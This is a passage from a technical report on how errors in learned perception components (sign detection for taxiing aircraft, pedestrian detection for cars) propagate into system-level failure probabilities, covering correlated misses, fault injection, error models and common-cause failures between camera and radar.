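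A lower confirmation threshold would result in fewer overlooked signs, but would also let a few spurious detections trigger a warning more easily. Pai analyses only scenes that contain a sign, and concedes that leaving out false positives makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

The network's true miss rate is unknown, so Pai also derives how many test images the developers need to estimate it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a measured average is far from the true one. To keep the probability of an error larger than ε to at most δ, the developers need at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124, which gives 26,393 images. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, with at most a 0.001 chance of error. That rate is still within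 the budget, as the second row of the table shows.

The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, which makes the number pessimistic. But the images must come from the same distribution as in operation, and the developers must not have used them to train or select the network. The images must also be independent, so twelve successive images of one sign don't count as twelve samples. If the testers take one image per sign to be safe, and each flight passes two signs, they need about 13,000 flights.

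### Twelve images of one sign

The binomial formula also needs independence between images, which is much harder to defend. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and needs the detection from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 metres and braking another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. They show the same sign from nearly the same angle, in the same light, through the same dirt on the lens. If the sign is faded or half hidden by snow in the first image, it will be in the other 11 too.

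Pai doesn't calculate how much this matters, but the same formula gives the answer. In the extreme case, all 12 images of a sign succeed or fail together, so voting doesn't help. The probability of overlooking a sign is then the same as the miss rate per image, 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

A milder case is more realistic. Let 1% of signs be hard to recognise, with a miss rate of 0.6 per image, and let the others have a rate of about 0.095, so that the average stays at 0.1. Even assume that the images of any given sign are independent. The system overlooks a hard sign with probability 0.665 and an ordinary one with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁵:

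0.01 × 0.665 + 0.99 × 0.000036 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻³

This is 33 times the budget, and almost all of it comes from the hard signs, which are one in a hundred. With ordinary signs at 0.1, the system would stay within the budget only if hard signs made up no more than about 1 in 4,400. A test set of 26,393 images would then include about six images of hard signs. These would move the average by roughly 0.0001, far less than the test's tolerance of 0.012, so we cannot tell from the average miss rate per image whether the system is safe enough.

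Dependence can also help the system. A network might always miss the sign in the first four images, because the sign is still small, and always recognise it in the other eight. It would miss the sign in a third of all images, more than three times the rate Pai allows, but would never overlook a sign completely. A miss rate of 0.1 per image is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the budget.

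Work on cars has run into the same difficulty. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) simplifies the problem by assuming that successive frames are independent. Under that assumption, a detector that finds 90% of people in single frames takes an average of only 1.1 frames to detect someone. But *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives evidence that such averages are a poor guide. In its experiments with one vehicle following another, the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did. A car could avoid a crash even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

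*The missing link* (2021) proposes a more careful way to get from errors in single frames to errors across a sequence. The safety argument states which patterns of errors across frames are dangerous, then uses a *linking expression*, a formula that bounds the probability of such a pattern using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula may differ between conditions, since rain can change how errors in successive frames are related. Pai's binomial tail is one possible linking expression, but it is correct only where errors are independent. For a faded sign in drizzle, a cautious engineer might use the crudest expression and assume that the system always misses the sign.

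*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does something similar for a robot whose detections come from a vision-language model. It calls correlation between observations the "key technical concern", sets aside part of the permitted risk for the worst contexts, and adds a margin for correlation over time in the rest. In the aircraft example, ordinary signs use up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the budget, leaving 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for hard signs. If the engineer counts every hard sign as missed, at most one sign in about 6,700 can be hard. Somebody then has to show that hard signs are that rare, which an inspector could at least check by visiting airports.

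Pai acknowledges that the images violate the assumption, since they form a correlated time series and the network's answers are therefore not independent. Pai defends the model as a way to specify requirements, not to verify them. Engineers can use it to choose sensible targets, as long as they test the finished component on real, correlated sequences. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random errors are the minimum to ask for.

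This defence works for some of Pai's ten requirements and fails for others. The first requirement is that the whole component overlook fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Because it isn't stated per image, a test on real sequences can check it whatever the correlation. The defence fails for the requirement of at most 0.1 misses per image. Pai claims that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", but the construction assumed independence. The network with 1% of hard signs satisfies the per-image requirement exactly and exceeds the budget 33 times over. Testing it on correlated images wouldn't reveal the problem if the testers only counted misses per image. Pai does ask for verification against all ten requirements, which protects a developer who does all of it but not one who stops after checking the recall figure on 26,393 images.

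Testing the first requirement directly is practical in this example. If the component confirms every sign in about 15,000 independent encounters, the testers can be 95% confident that it meets the budget. For 99.9% confidence, in line with Pai's choice of δ, they need about 34,500 encounters. That is about 30% more than the 26,393 independent images in the per-image test, but the direct test needs no assumption about how successive images are related. The budget here is lenient, however, because a pilot is also looking out for the signs. For a hazardous failure with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per encounter, the 95% test would take 30 million encounters without a miss. Developers of such systems will want to calculate the rate from single images instead, and this is where the independence assumption is most dangerous.

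The same mistake is easy to make in the car's fault tree. The detector's entry there is a probability of failure per encounter, but a claim that a detector finds 99.9% of the pedestrians in its test set usually counts people in separate images. An analyst can't enter the remaining 0.1% in the tree without first stating how misses in successive images are correlated.

### When the mix of inputs changes

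The definition ties the failure probability to a distribution of inputs, so the probability may no longer hold when that distribution changes, for example because an airline opens a winter route or an airport replaces its lamps. Pai recommends describing the operational design domain carefully and stating the probability only for a period in which the inputs should remain stable.

The voting that turned a mediocre network into a good component also makes the system more sensitive to such changes. Even if the images are independent, a rise in the miss rate per image from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the probability of overlooking a sign more than 13-fold, to over three times the budget. The increase is this large because the main term of the formula contains the seventh power of the miss rate.

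One way to follow such changes is to estimate the miss rate separately for each condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and keep an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for each. They assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate only within a situation. They tested the method with a current object detector on a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people overall and 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

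The sample of 22 is small, and Herd and colleagues' estimate for fog, 25%, has a high stated uncertainty. Still, if the true rate were 65%, a result this poor would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, assuming the 22 detections are independent. They may not be, since several of the people may have been in the same image. For a truck on a foggy night, the data contain a single case, which the detector missed. The method estimates the rate there as one third instead of zero, and labels that estimate as mostly guesswork.

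Weighted by how often each situation occurs, the estimates still average 65%. But the analyst can now change the weights, as in the earlier calculation for dusk, to adapt the estimate to a foggier route without new images. Herd and colleagues also update the estimates from operation, for example while the detector runs in shadow mode, without control over the vehicle. When the situation is uncertain, they divide each result among the possible situations, so a miss with an 80% chance of having happened in fog counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog.

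The method depends on recognising the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-daylight results into the fog category to imitate a faulty classifier, and the estimate for fog rose towards the one for daylight. Fog had so few genuine observations that even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect. The method also can't account for a change missing from the list of situations, such as a new sign design. Within a situation, successive images of the same person remain as correlated as before, so the method improves the estimate of the miss rate per image but doesn't supply the linking expression.

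### Insufficiencies beside failures

Pai's tree has a single event for everything that the learned component gets wrong. Engineers who want to prevent the misses need to break that event down into its causes. Published figures suggest that this part of the tree can be larger than the part that covers faults. According to *The Safety Shell* (2023), an earlier study of disengagements, in which an automated vehicle's driving system gives up control, attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. Disengagements are not accidents, and assigning their causes took judgment, but a tree that contained only faults would leave out most of these events.

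Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes how engineers at Siemens extended component fault trees to cover the insufficiencies of learned components as well as failures. They add a new kind of event, the *deficiency*, which combines an insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. For the pedestrian detector, one deficiency would be the inability to handle low contrast between clothing and background (the insufficiency) at dusk (the trigger). A deficiency feeds the same gates as a broken camera, so the usual software can find cut sets that include both kinds of event, such as a deficiency in the camera channel and a hardware failure in the radar.

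The Siemens team tried the method on a small rover that brakes automatically. It has ultrasonic distance sensors, a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, and a component that fuses their outputs. The team built trees for two top events, a collision and an unintended stop, with one element for each component from the actuators back to the sensors. They used the cut sets to find places where nothing prevented a deficiency from causing the hazard. The method also applies to conventional parts. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) mentions a radar's limited range and a steering system's limited force as insufficiencies.

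The Siemens analysis was purely qualitative. Zeller reported in 2023 that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available, and suggested Bayesian networks as a possible route. The definition of failure probability gives a starting point, which is to multiply the probability of a deficiency's triggering condition by the probability of a failure under that condition. The 1% of signs that are hard make up a deficiency with probability 0.01 × 0.665, which dominates the result just as a weak valve would. Airport records or weather data can supply the first factor, but only tests under the condition can supply the second.

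For this reason it often makes sense to draw the condition and the insufficiency as separate events joined by an AND gate, an option that Zeller also raises. If dusk is a separate event, it can feed every component that dusk affects, and the cut sets will count it only once, like the shared brake controller. However, this makes the tree bigger, and analysts have to identify the conditions first. Zeller considers this very challenging in an open world, where each new scenario may bring its own deficiencies.

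Both approaches also reduce the learned component's output to a yes or a no. In Pai's example, an image is a hit or a miss, and a correctly detected sign with a badly placed box around it counts as a miss. A car's detector can cause harm in a less clear-cut way. In an example from *The missing link*, it detects the oncoming vehicle but gets its position slightly wrong in frame after frame. The planner computes the wrong speed from these positions, calculates that there is time to turn left, and steers the car into the vehicle's path.

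## How an error changes between sensor and actuator

In the left-turn example, the detector was only slightly wrong, and the collision came from what later stages computed from its output. A much larger detector error can disappear before the car acts. To find out whether an error will cause a collision or disappear, an engineer has to follow it through every stage, including two that this report has so far treated as part of the braking car's planner. A *tracker* links the detections in successive images into one moving object, and a *predictor* extends each object's path a few seconds into the future.

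### Ordinary faults inside the learned component

A detector is also a program running on a chip, so conventional faults can affect it. The best known is the bit flip, in which radiation or a weak circuit changes a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flip in an intermediate result affects one image, whereas a flip in a stored weight affects every image until the software reloads the network.

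Networks absorb many of these errors. A common type of unit outputs zero for any negative input, so an error that makes a negative input more negative has no effect. The detector then compares each final score with a threshold, and a drop from 0.93 to 0.88 leaves the box in place if both scores are above it. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that early injection studies on perception networks alone found silent data corruption, a wrong result without a crash or warning, at rates of up to 20%.

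Corruption that gets through can still look like valid output. Some faults produce the value NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater than any number always returns false. A detector that keeps only boxes with scores above 0.5 therefore drops a box whose score is NaN. If that box marked a pedestrian, the planner receives a well-formed list with the pedestrian missing.

Such values may be more common than researchers assume in injection experiments. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes over three million simulator hours of tests on faults in the logic gates of a modern graphics processor, the usual chip for running networks. The corrupted results included NaNs, infinities and values reset to zero as well as bit flips, and most of the flips changed more than one bit. The test programs were small benchmarks, so we don't know whether a real detector would do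 better or worse under these faults than under the single-bit flips that most researchers inject.

A miscalibrated camera can make the car misjudge where a pedestrian is, even when the network's box fits the pedestrian in the image. The car uses the camera's mounting angle to convert the box's position in the image into a position on the road. If a knock turns the camera by 1°, a pedestrian 30 m away appears about half a metre to one side. At 5° the shift is 2.6 m, enough for the car to place someone who is in the lane on the pavement.

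A late image correctly shows the street as it was a moment ago. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) lists overloaded processors, memory bottlenecks and slow data links among the causes of delay. If a car is approaching a stationary pedestrian at 15 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s makes the pedestrian seem 4.5 m further away than they are. If an image arrives so late that the software discards it, the delay becomes an omission.

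Mismatched pre-processing is a design mistake with similar symptoms. Before an image reaches the network, software resizes it and rescales its brightness values, and must do so exactly as in training. If the vehicle's software swaps the red and blue channels, every pixel still has a valid value. The network may still detect most people, so a short test drive might not reveal the mistake.

The output can look normal in all these cases because a network computes an answer for any input array of the right size. Checking the answer's format doesn't reveal the error, and a range check catches only the most extreme values.

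### From the detector to the brakes

The same error can meet a different fate at each stage.

| Stage | What it does | How an error can disappear | How it can change or grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Turns light into images | The next image replaces a bad one | A slow link makes a correct image outdated |
| Perception | Turns images into boxes and labels | Slightly wrong pixels leave the boxes unchanged | Blur (a wrong value) becomes a missing box (an omission) |
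| Tracking | Turns boxes into objects with a speed | The tracker bridges a short gap | A brief false detection becomes a lasting object |
| Prediction | Turns objects into future paths | The wrong path leads away from the car | A small speed error becomes a large position error |
| Planning | Chooses the car's path and speed | The decision would have been the same anyway | A tiny error tips the decision from braking to driving on |
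| Control | Sends pedal and steering commands | Smoothing absorbs a brief jump | A lasting error goes straight to the wheels |

A tracker's rules can hide some detection errors from the planner and prolong others. Suppose a tracker processes ten images per second, accepts a new object after three detections in a row, and deletes an object after five misses in a row. A known pedestrian can then go undetected for four images without the planner losing track of them. But a pedestrian who has just appeared is confirmed two images, or 0.2 s, after the first detection, and a phantom detected three times in a row stays on the list for almost another half-second.

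Constant and growing errors affect prediction very differently. If the detector places a cyclist half a metre too far away in every image, the error cancels out when the tracker calculates the cyclist's speed. If the error grows by 0.1 m per image, at ten images per second, the calculated speed is wrong by 1 m/s, and the position predicted three seconds ahead is off by another 3 m.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, derived general rules of this kind from a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. The attacks are deliberate, but a planner reacts the same way to a false object whatever its origin. By default, an error keeps its properties from one stage to the next. Tracking can make an intermittent error continuous, and prediction can turn an error at medium range into a conflict close to the car. Where the car combines data from several sensors, the error continues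 only if it dominates the combined result. An error can cause a collision or hard braking only if it ends up close to the car.

Their example is a false vehicle that an attacker creates by sending laser pulses into a lidar. Modern sensors make it difficult to place this vehicle within 5 m of the car, where it would trigger the brakes directly, but creating a moving one at medium range is easier. The tracker continues to track it, the predictor extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard. An engineer who checked only whether the false vehicle was close enough to trigger the brakes directly would have dismissed it. The rules are qualitative, however. Experts drew the graphs by hand, and they show which routes an error can take but not how often it takes them.

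Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured part of this in *MoDitector*. They took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each test three times. These are the average shares of drives that then failed.

| Module whose output they disturbed | Small noise | Moderate noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (size or position of boxes) | 3% at 10% | 4% at 20% | 19% at 50% |
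| Prediction (points on paths) | 1% at 0.1 m | 17% at 0.5 m | 45% at 1 m |
| Planning (points on the car's path) | 3% at 0.1 m | 15% at 0.2 m | 31% at 0.5 m |

The paper reports 6% for moderate perception noise, but its three runs average 4%. Half a metre of noise does almost twice as much harm in the planned path as in the predictions, which fits the idea that fewer stages remain to absorb it. The low figures for perception don't cover missed pedestrians, because Wang and colleagues moved and resized boxes but never deleted one.

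### How many images the car can afford to miss

For a missed pedestrian, simple mechanics gives the answer. The braking car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². The pedestrian first becomes visible, standing in its lane, at 30 m. Ignoring the time the brakes take to respond, the stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 15² / 12 = 18.75 m

That leaves 11.25 m, which the car covers in 0.75 s. If it starts braking at a distance d from the pedestrian, and d is too short to stop in, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(v² − 2ad).

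| Images missed at 10 per second | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | Stops with 11.25 m to spare |
| 7 | 19.5 m | Stops with 0.75 m to spare |
| 8 | 18 m | Impact at 3.0 m/s |
| 10 | 15 m | Impact at 6.7 m/s |
| 12 | 12 m | Impact at 9.0 m/s |

The car can still stop in time if the detector misses the pedestrian in seven images, but not if it misses eight. If the tracker waits for three detections in a row, the limit falls to five misses. At 20 m/s, the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s even if the detector works perfectly.

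If the detector misses the pedestrian in eight of 100 successive images, its detection rate is 92% regardless of when the misses occur, but their effect on the car depends on their timing. If the misses are scattered, the car brakes at most one image late. If they are the first eight images, the car hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s. If they come after the car has stopped, they have no effect.

Average accuracy predicts system safety poorly because it gives every image the same weight, while the outcome depends on how many misses come in a row, how fast the car is moving and how much room it has left. Jha and colleagues call that remaining room the *safety potential*, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the stopping distance. In the example, it is 11.25 m when the pedestrian comes into view, so an error that uses up 10 m of it causes no collision and doesn't appear in accident statistics.

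### Injecting faults into whole driving systems

Researchers usually measure how much masking happens in a complete system by injecting faults into it. Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI and used it in simulation on two industrial driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. They made 5,000 random injections over several weeks. Of the single-bit flips, 1.93% silently corrupted the commands to the actuators, and 7.35% of injections crashed or froze the software. None of the injections led to a safety hazard.

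A brief error in driving software may do no harm for three reasons. The software recalculates everything 60 to 100 times a second, so fresh data soon replace a corrupted result. A Kalman filter, which combines new measurements with a prediction from old ones, smooths out jumps, as does a controller that prevents sudden changes in commands. And the road ahead is usually clear enough that a brief wrong command doesn't matter.

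The last reason makes it worth looking for the moments when an error does matter. Jha and colleagues compiled a list of 98,400 faults, each of which set a module's output to its lowest or highest value at a particular moment. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days, so they used a Bayesian network to predict how each fault would change the safety potential, and selected those it predicted would lower the potential from positive to zero or below. This took under four hours and produced 561 candidates, of which 460 caused a hazard when simulated. All 460 were in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

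In one of these scenes, a vehicle is travelling at 33.5 m/s on a motorway when another cuts in, and the safety potential falls from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment the tool raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. The same fault would probably have been harmless a second earlier.

The counts of zero and 460 hazards are not fully comparable, because the random injections must have been milder on the whole. At least one in 214 of the faults on the list was hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have found about 23 hazards. Presumably many of the random injections were bit flips that died out inside the processor. Even so, the clustering in 68 scenes would be hard to explain if the fault alone determined the harm.

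DriveFI is from 2019, and both driving systems it tested have changed since. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports more recent tests with *hardware in the loop*, where the driving software runs on the kind of embedded computer a vehicle would carry while a simulator supplies the traffic. The tested system had separate perception, planning and control modules. The next table shows how often it completed each manoeuvre when a given share of camera frames was missing.

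| Manoeuvre | 1% missing | 2% missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The software and the fault are the same in every row, but losing 10% of the frames causes 6% of following attempts and 45% of overtaking attempts to fail. Nobody could calculate these figures from the detector's accuracy. Yuan and Kurdahi also tested a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. It has no tracker or planner that could stop an error, but with 10% of frames missing it still completed 85% of sharp bends, not far below the modular system.

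When they flipped bits in processor registers instead, the flips did the least harm in the perception module, more in planning, and the most in control. Control flips were particularly damaging in sharp bends, where a wrong steering command takes effect within moments. Their paper is mainly about having a language model write such tests automatically. The generated tests reproduced the same order of vulnerability, though not the exact values (62% instead of 55% for overtaking with a tenth of the frames missing).

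Injecting a chosen error shows its effects, but not which errors the system makes by itself. Wang and colleagues search for those errors with a tool that repeatedly changes a simulated traffic scene. The tool favours changes that bring the car closer to a crash and make one chosen module perform worse while the others stay correct. It accepts a crash only if the chosen module was the only one in error shortly before.

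The tool therefore has to judge each module separately, allowing for errors already in its inputs. It shifts the true paths by the detector's position error before comparing them with the predicted ones, so that it doesn't count the detector's error as a prediction error. It counts the planner as wrong if the planned path hits an object on the list the planner received, and the controller as wrong if the car departs from the plan. In tests on Pylot, an open-source driving system, the tool found an average of 216.7 such crashes, against 79.0 for the best of three other search methods. Prediction accounted for 75.3 of them, planning for 71.7, perception for 55.3 and control for 14.3.

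These counts don't show which module is most dangerous on the road, because they depend on the search and on the thresholds that Wang and colleagues set for each module. The formula for perception error, as printed, also averages over only the objects that the detector found, so a vehicle missed completely would not count as an error.

### Replacing the detector with its errors

Rendering every camera image and running a network on it makes simulation slow. A *perception error model* avoids both steps. It takes the true positions of all objects from the simulator, adds errors like those the detector would make, and passes the result, W + ε, to the planner. Here W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is a random error with the same statistics as the detector's errors.

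Those statistics have to include timing. A Markov chain is a simple way to include it, because the chance of missing an object in the next image depends on whether the detector missed it in this one. Suppose a detector loses a visible pedestrian with probability 0.01 per image and, after losing one, finds it again with probability 0.1 per image. It misses the pedestrian in 9% of images, and its gaps last ten images on average. A second detector that loses pedestrians with probability 0.1 and always finds them again in the next image also has a 9% miss rate. In the braking example, the first detector misses the pedestrian in all of the first eight images in about 4% of encounters, while the second never does.

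More elaborate models learn such patterns from recorded driving data. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some of the earlier ones could remove or displace an object but never add a nonexistent one, because they started from objects that existed in the simulation.

Nascimento and colleagues injected six types of error at this point, including phantoms. In their simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a street through gaps between five vehicles that have right of way. They compared 8,695 runs without injected errors, about 1% of which ended in a collision, with 9,661 runs in which errors could occur.

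| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance by a fixed percentage | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The ratios probably understate the effect of an error when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, each run had a probability between 1% and 50% of containing an error, which then lasted for the whole run. Averaged over the five probabilities tested, the error appeared in only about 18% of those runs. The result for wrong distances is compatible with anything from a lower risk to nearly three times the odds, so it does not show that wrong distances are harmless.

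The study's other main finding, that injected errors reduced the smallest gap to another vehicle from 8.62 m to 7.02 m, is harder to accept. If the errors caused this, frequent errors should reduce the gap much more than rare ones. But in the study's analysis, whether injection was switched on explains 28% of the variation in the gap, and adding the probability of an error explains almost no more. Something else may have differed between the runs with and without injection. Collisions, in contrast, did depend strongly on the error probability.

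### When the car's reaction changes the next image

In a closed loop, an error can also affect what the sensors record next. A car that misses a pedestrian keeps its speed, so the next image shows the pedestrian closer and larger. This makes detection easier but leaves less room to stop. A car that briefly fails to detect the vehicle ahead may speed up, then brake hard when it detects the vehicle again at a much shorter distance. Recorded test data can't show these effects because the recorded images don't change in response to the car's actions.

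Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, analyse the loop using a model of perception errors. In the model, a Markov chain switches the detector between seeing and missing the vehicle ahead, and random noise disturbs its measurements. They derive a condition under which the car's average squared deviation from the desired distance and speed stays bounded, and they calculate a limit on that deviation. The limit rises with the noise. They also give a method for calculating a controller that satisfies the condition.

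A version with a single number shows what such a condition involves. Let the deviation shrink at a rate a while the car sees the vehicle and grow at a rate b while it doesn't. Let the detector lose the vehicle at a rate L and find it again at a rate F, all per second. The average squared deviation then stays bounded only if

F > 2b + (b/a) × L

With a = b = 1, the requirement is F > 2 + L. Yan and colleagues tested a low miss rate (L = 0.5, F = 4) and a high one (L = 3, F = 4). In the simplified version, the low rate satisfies the condition and the high rate violates it, since 4 is less than 5. At the high rate, the detector sees the vehicle 57% of the time, but occasional long gaps let the deviation grow so large that these gaps dominate the average. If L and F were both ten times higher, the detector would miss the vehicle for the same fraction of the time, but in gaps a tenth as long,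 and the condition would hold again (40 > 32).

Their simulations of a cruise control system show a similar threshold. At the low rate, where the detector misses the vehicle 11% of the time, all four controllers they compared held the distance to the vehicle ahead. At the high rate, with a vehicle ahead that kept changing speed, every controller except their own failed to do so, and there were collisions within seconds. One of the three that failed was the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car.

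*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the same team, adds an unknown bias to the errors. The bias may vary over time but stays within a limit. In the paper's 200 trials, the detector missed the vehicle 40% of the time, in gaps averaging about 0.03 s, and the intelligent driver model again failed to settle. A controller designed only for stability avoided collisions but converged slowly and accelerated and braked violently. Another, designed to limit both deviation and control effort, converged quickly and drove smoothly.

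Whether results of this kind can become guarantees for a whole vehicle depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real car. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the rates of losing and finding the vehicle in advance, although these change with weather and light. The controller also uses one setting when the detector detects the vehicle and another when it doesn't, so it must be able to distinguish the two cases at every moment. That is reasonable for a vehicle it was following a moment ago, but not for a pedestrian who has never been detected. Finally, the model assumes that the car still gets a noisy measurement of the relative speed during a gap in detection, which a camera that has lost the vehicle may not provide.

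### What simulation leaves out

All these experiments estimate what happens once an error is present, but not how often it will be present on a real road. A fault tree needs both numbers. Nascimento and colleagues state that they don't model the physics of sensors, and their controller is deliberately simple. A more capable planner might avoid many of the collisions in their experiments or cause new kinds.

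According to Yuan and Kurdahi, simulation alone also can't fully capture irregular delays and computing faults on the vehicle's own processor. Running the software on real hardware helps capture these, but the images still come from a simulator, so the test can't show whether the detector would miss a real person at dusk.

Most of the experiments also disturb one thing at a time, but several errors can occur together. Wang and colleagues examined 363 crashes found by two older search tools and could not attribute 237 of them to a single module, usually because several modules had produced errors before the impact. On a wet evening, a camera may miss more people, locate the others less accurately and deliver its images late within the same few seconds.

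## Redundant channels that fail together

Heavy rain blurs a camera's images and weakens the echoes that return to a radar. The car with both sensors was supposed to miss only about one pedestrian in 100,000, because its fault tree multiplied the camera detector's miss rate of 10⁻³ by the radar's 10⁻². If rain makes both worse at the same time, the real miss rate is higher.

### When an AND gate may multiply

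For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To get the probability that A and B both occur, an AND gate multiplies P(A) by P(B) instead of P(B | A). This is correct only if A and B are independent, meaning that A's occurrence doesn't change the probability of B. A *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail from one shared cause, violates this condition.

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which engineers use for duplicated pumps, valves and similar hardware. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Two identical channels with failure probability p then fail together with a probability of about

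βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that independence predicts. A third channel would hardly help, because the shared-cause term, βp, stays at 10⁻⁴ however many channels there are. In the fault tree, the shared cause is a basic event that bypasses the AND gate, like the car's single brake controller.

Analysts need only one extra number to use the model, which they estimate from failure records or a design checklist. But the model fits a camera and a radar poorly, because the two sensors have different failure probabilities and rain makes their misses more likely but not certain.

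### A camera and a radar in heavy rain

Suppose 1% of encounters take place in heavy rain, where the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 20 and the radar misses half. Their average miss rates over all encounters stay at 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so both must miss less often than average in other weather. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
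|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Other weather | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.000003 |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |

Both channels now miss the same pedestrian with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 times the predicted 10⁻⁵, and 99% of these joint misses happen in the rain. The radar reduces the car's total failure probability about fourfold instead of ninetyfold. Testing each channel separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each channel's average miss rate is exactly the one used in the fault tree.

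In general, let d and r be the miss probabilities of the detector and the radar in a given situation. Then

P(both miss) = (average of d) × (average of r) + Cov(d, r)

Multiplying the means of d and r leaves out their covariance, which is the average, over all situations, of d's deviation from its mean times r's deviation from its mean. In the example, the product of the means is 10⁻⁵ and the covariance is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

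Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive this formula for any division of situations into classes, with a second covariance term for dependence that remains inside a class. Some dependence usually remains, because a class such as "heavy rain" ranges from a steady downpour to a cloudburst. If the two channels' miss rates are 0.09 and 0.8 in the worse half of the rainy encounters and 0.01 and 0.2 in the other half, the averages for rain don't change, but the joint miss probability rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators treat the sum over classes as a claim limit, the most favourable figure a developer may claim.

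Two channels can also have opposite weaknesses, which makes the covariance negative. If the detector does badly in 1% of encounters and the radar in a different 1%, at the same rates as before, the joint miss probability is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, only a quarter less than independence predicts. Separate weaknesses can therefore lower the joint miss probability far less than a shared weakness can raise it.

An analyst could summarise the rain example as a β of 0.25, since a quarter of the detector's misses coincide with the radar's. But in a drier city, where 0.1% of encounters are in heavy rain, the same two sensors would have a β of 0.05, so it is safer to model the weather explicitly. Tolo and Andrews give the general rule that two events which depend on each other only through a third become independent once the state of the third is known. The analyst can therefore calculate the tree once for heavy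 rain and once for other weather, then weight the results by how often each occurs.

### Programs written separately

The formula comes from software research. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter selects the majority output. Its advocates expected teams that never spoke to each other to make unrelated mistakes.

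Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if the teams really do work independently. Their model gives every input what later authors call a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on that input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on it with probability θ², so over all inputs

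P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Littlewood and colleagues constructed an example with five possible inputs in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034, but the true probability is 0.0037, more than 100 times as high.

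Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each input has a separate difficulty under each method, so the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two difficulties, as with the camera and the radar. Forcing the teams to differ helps if the methods are equally good on average. If one method is much worse, a pair of programs written with different methods can be less reliable than a pair written with the better method, even when the methods are very different.

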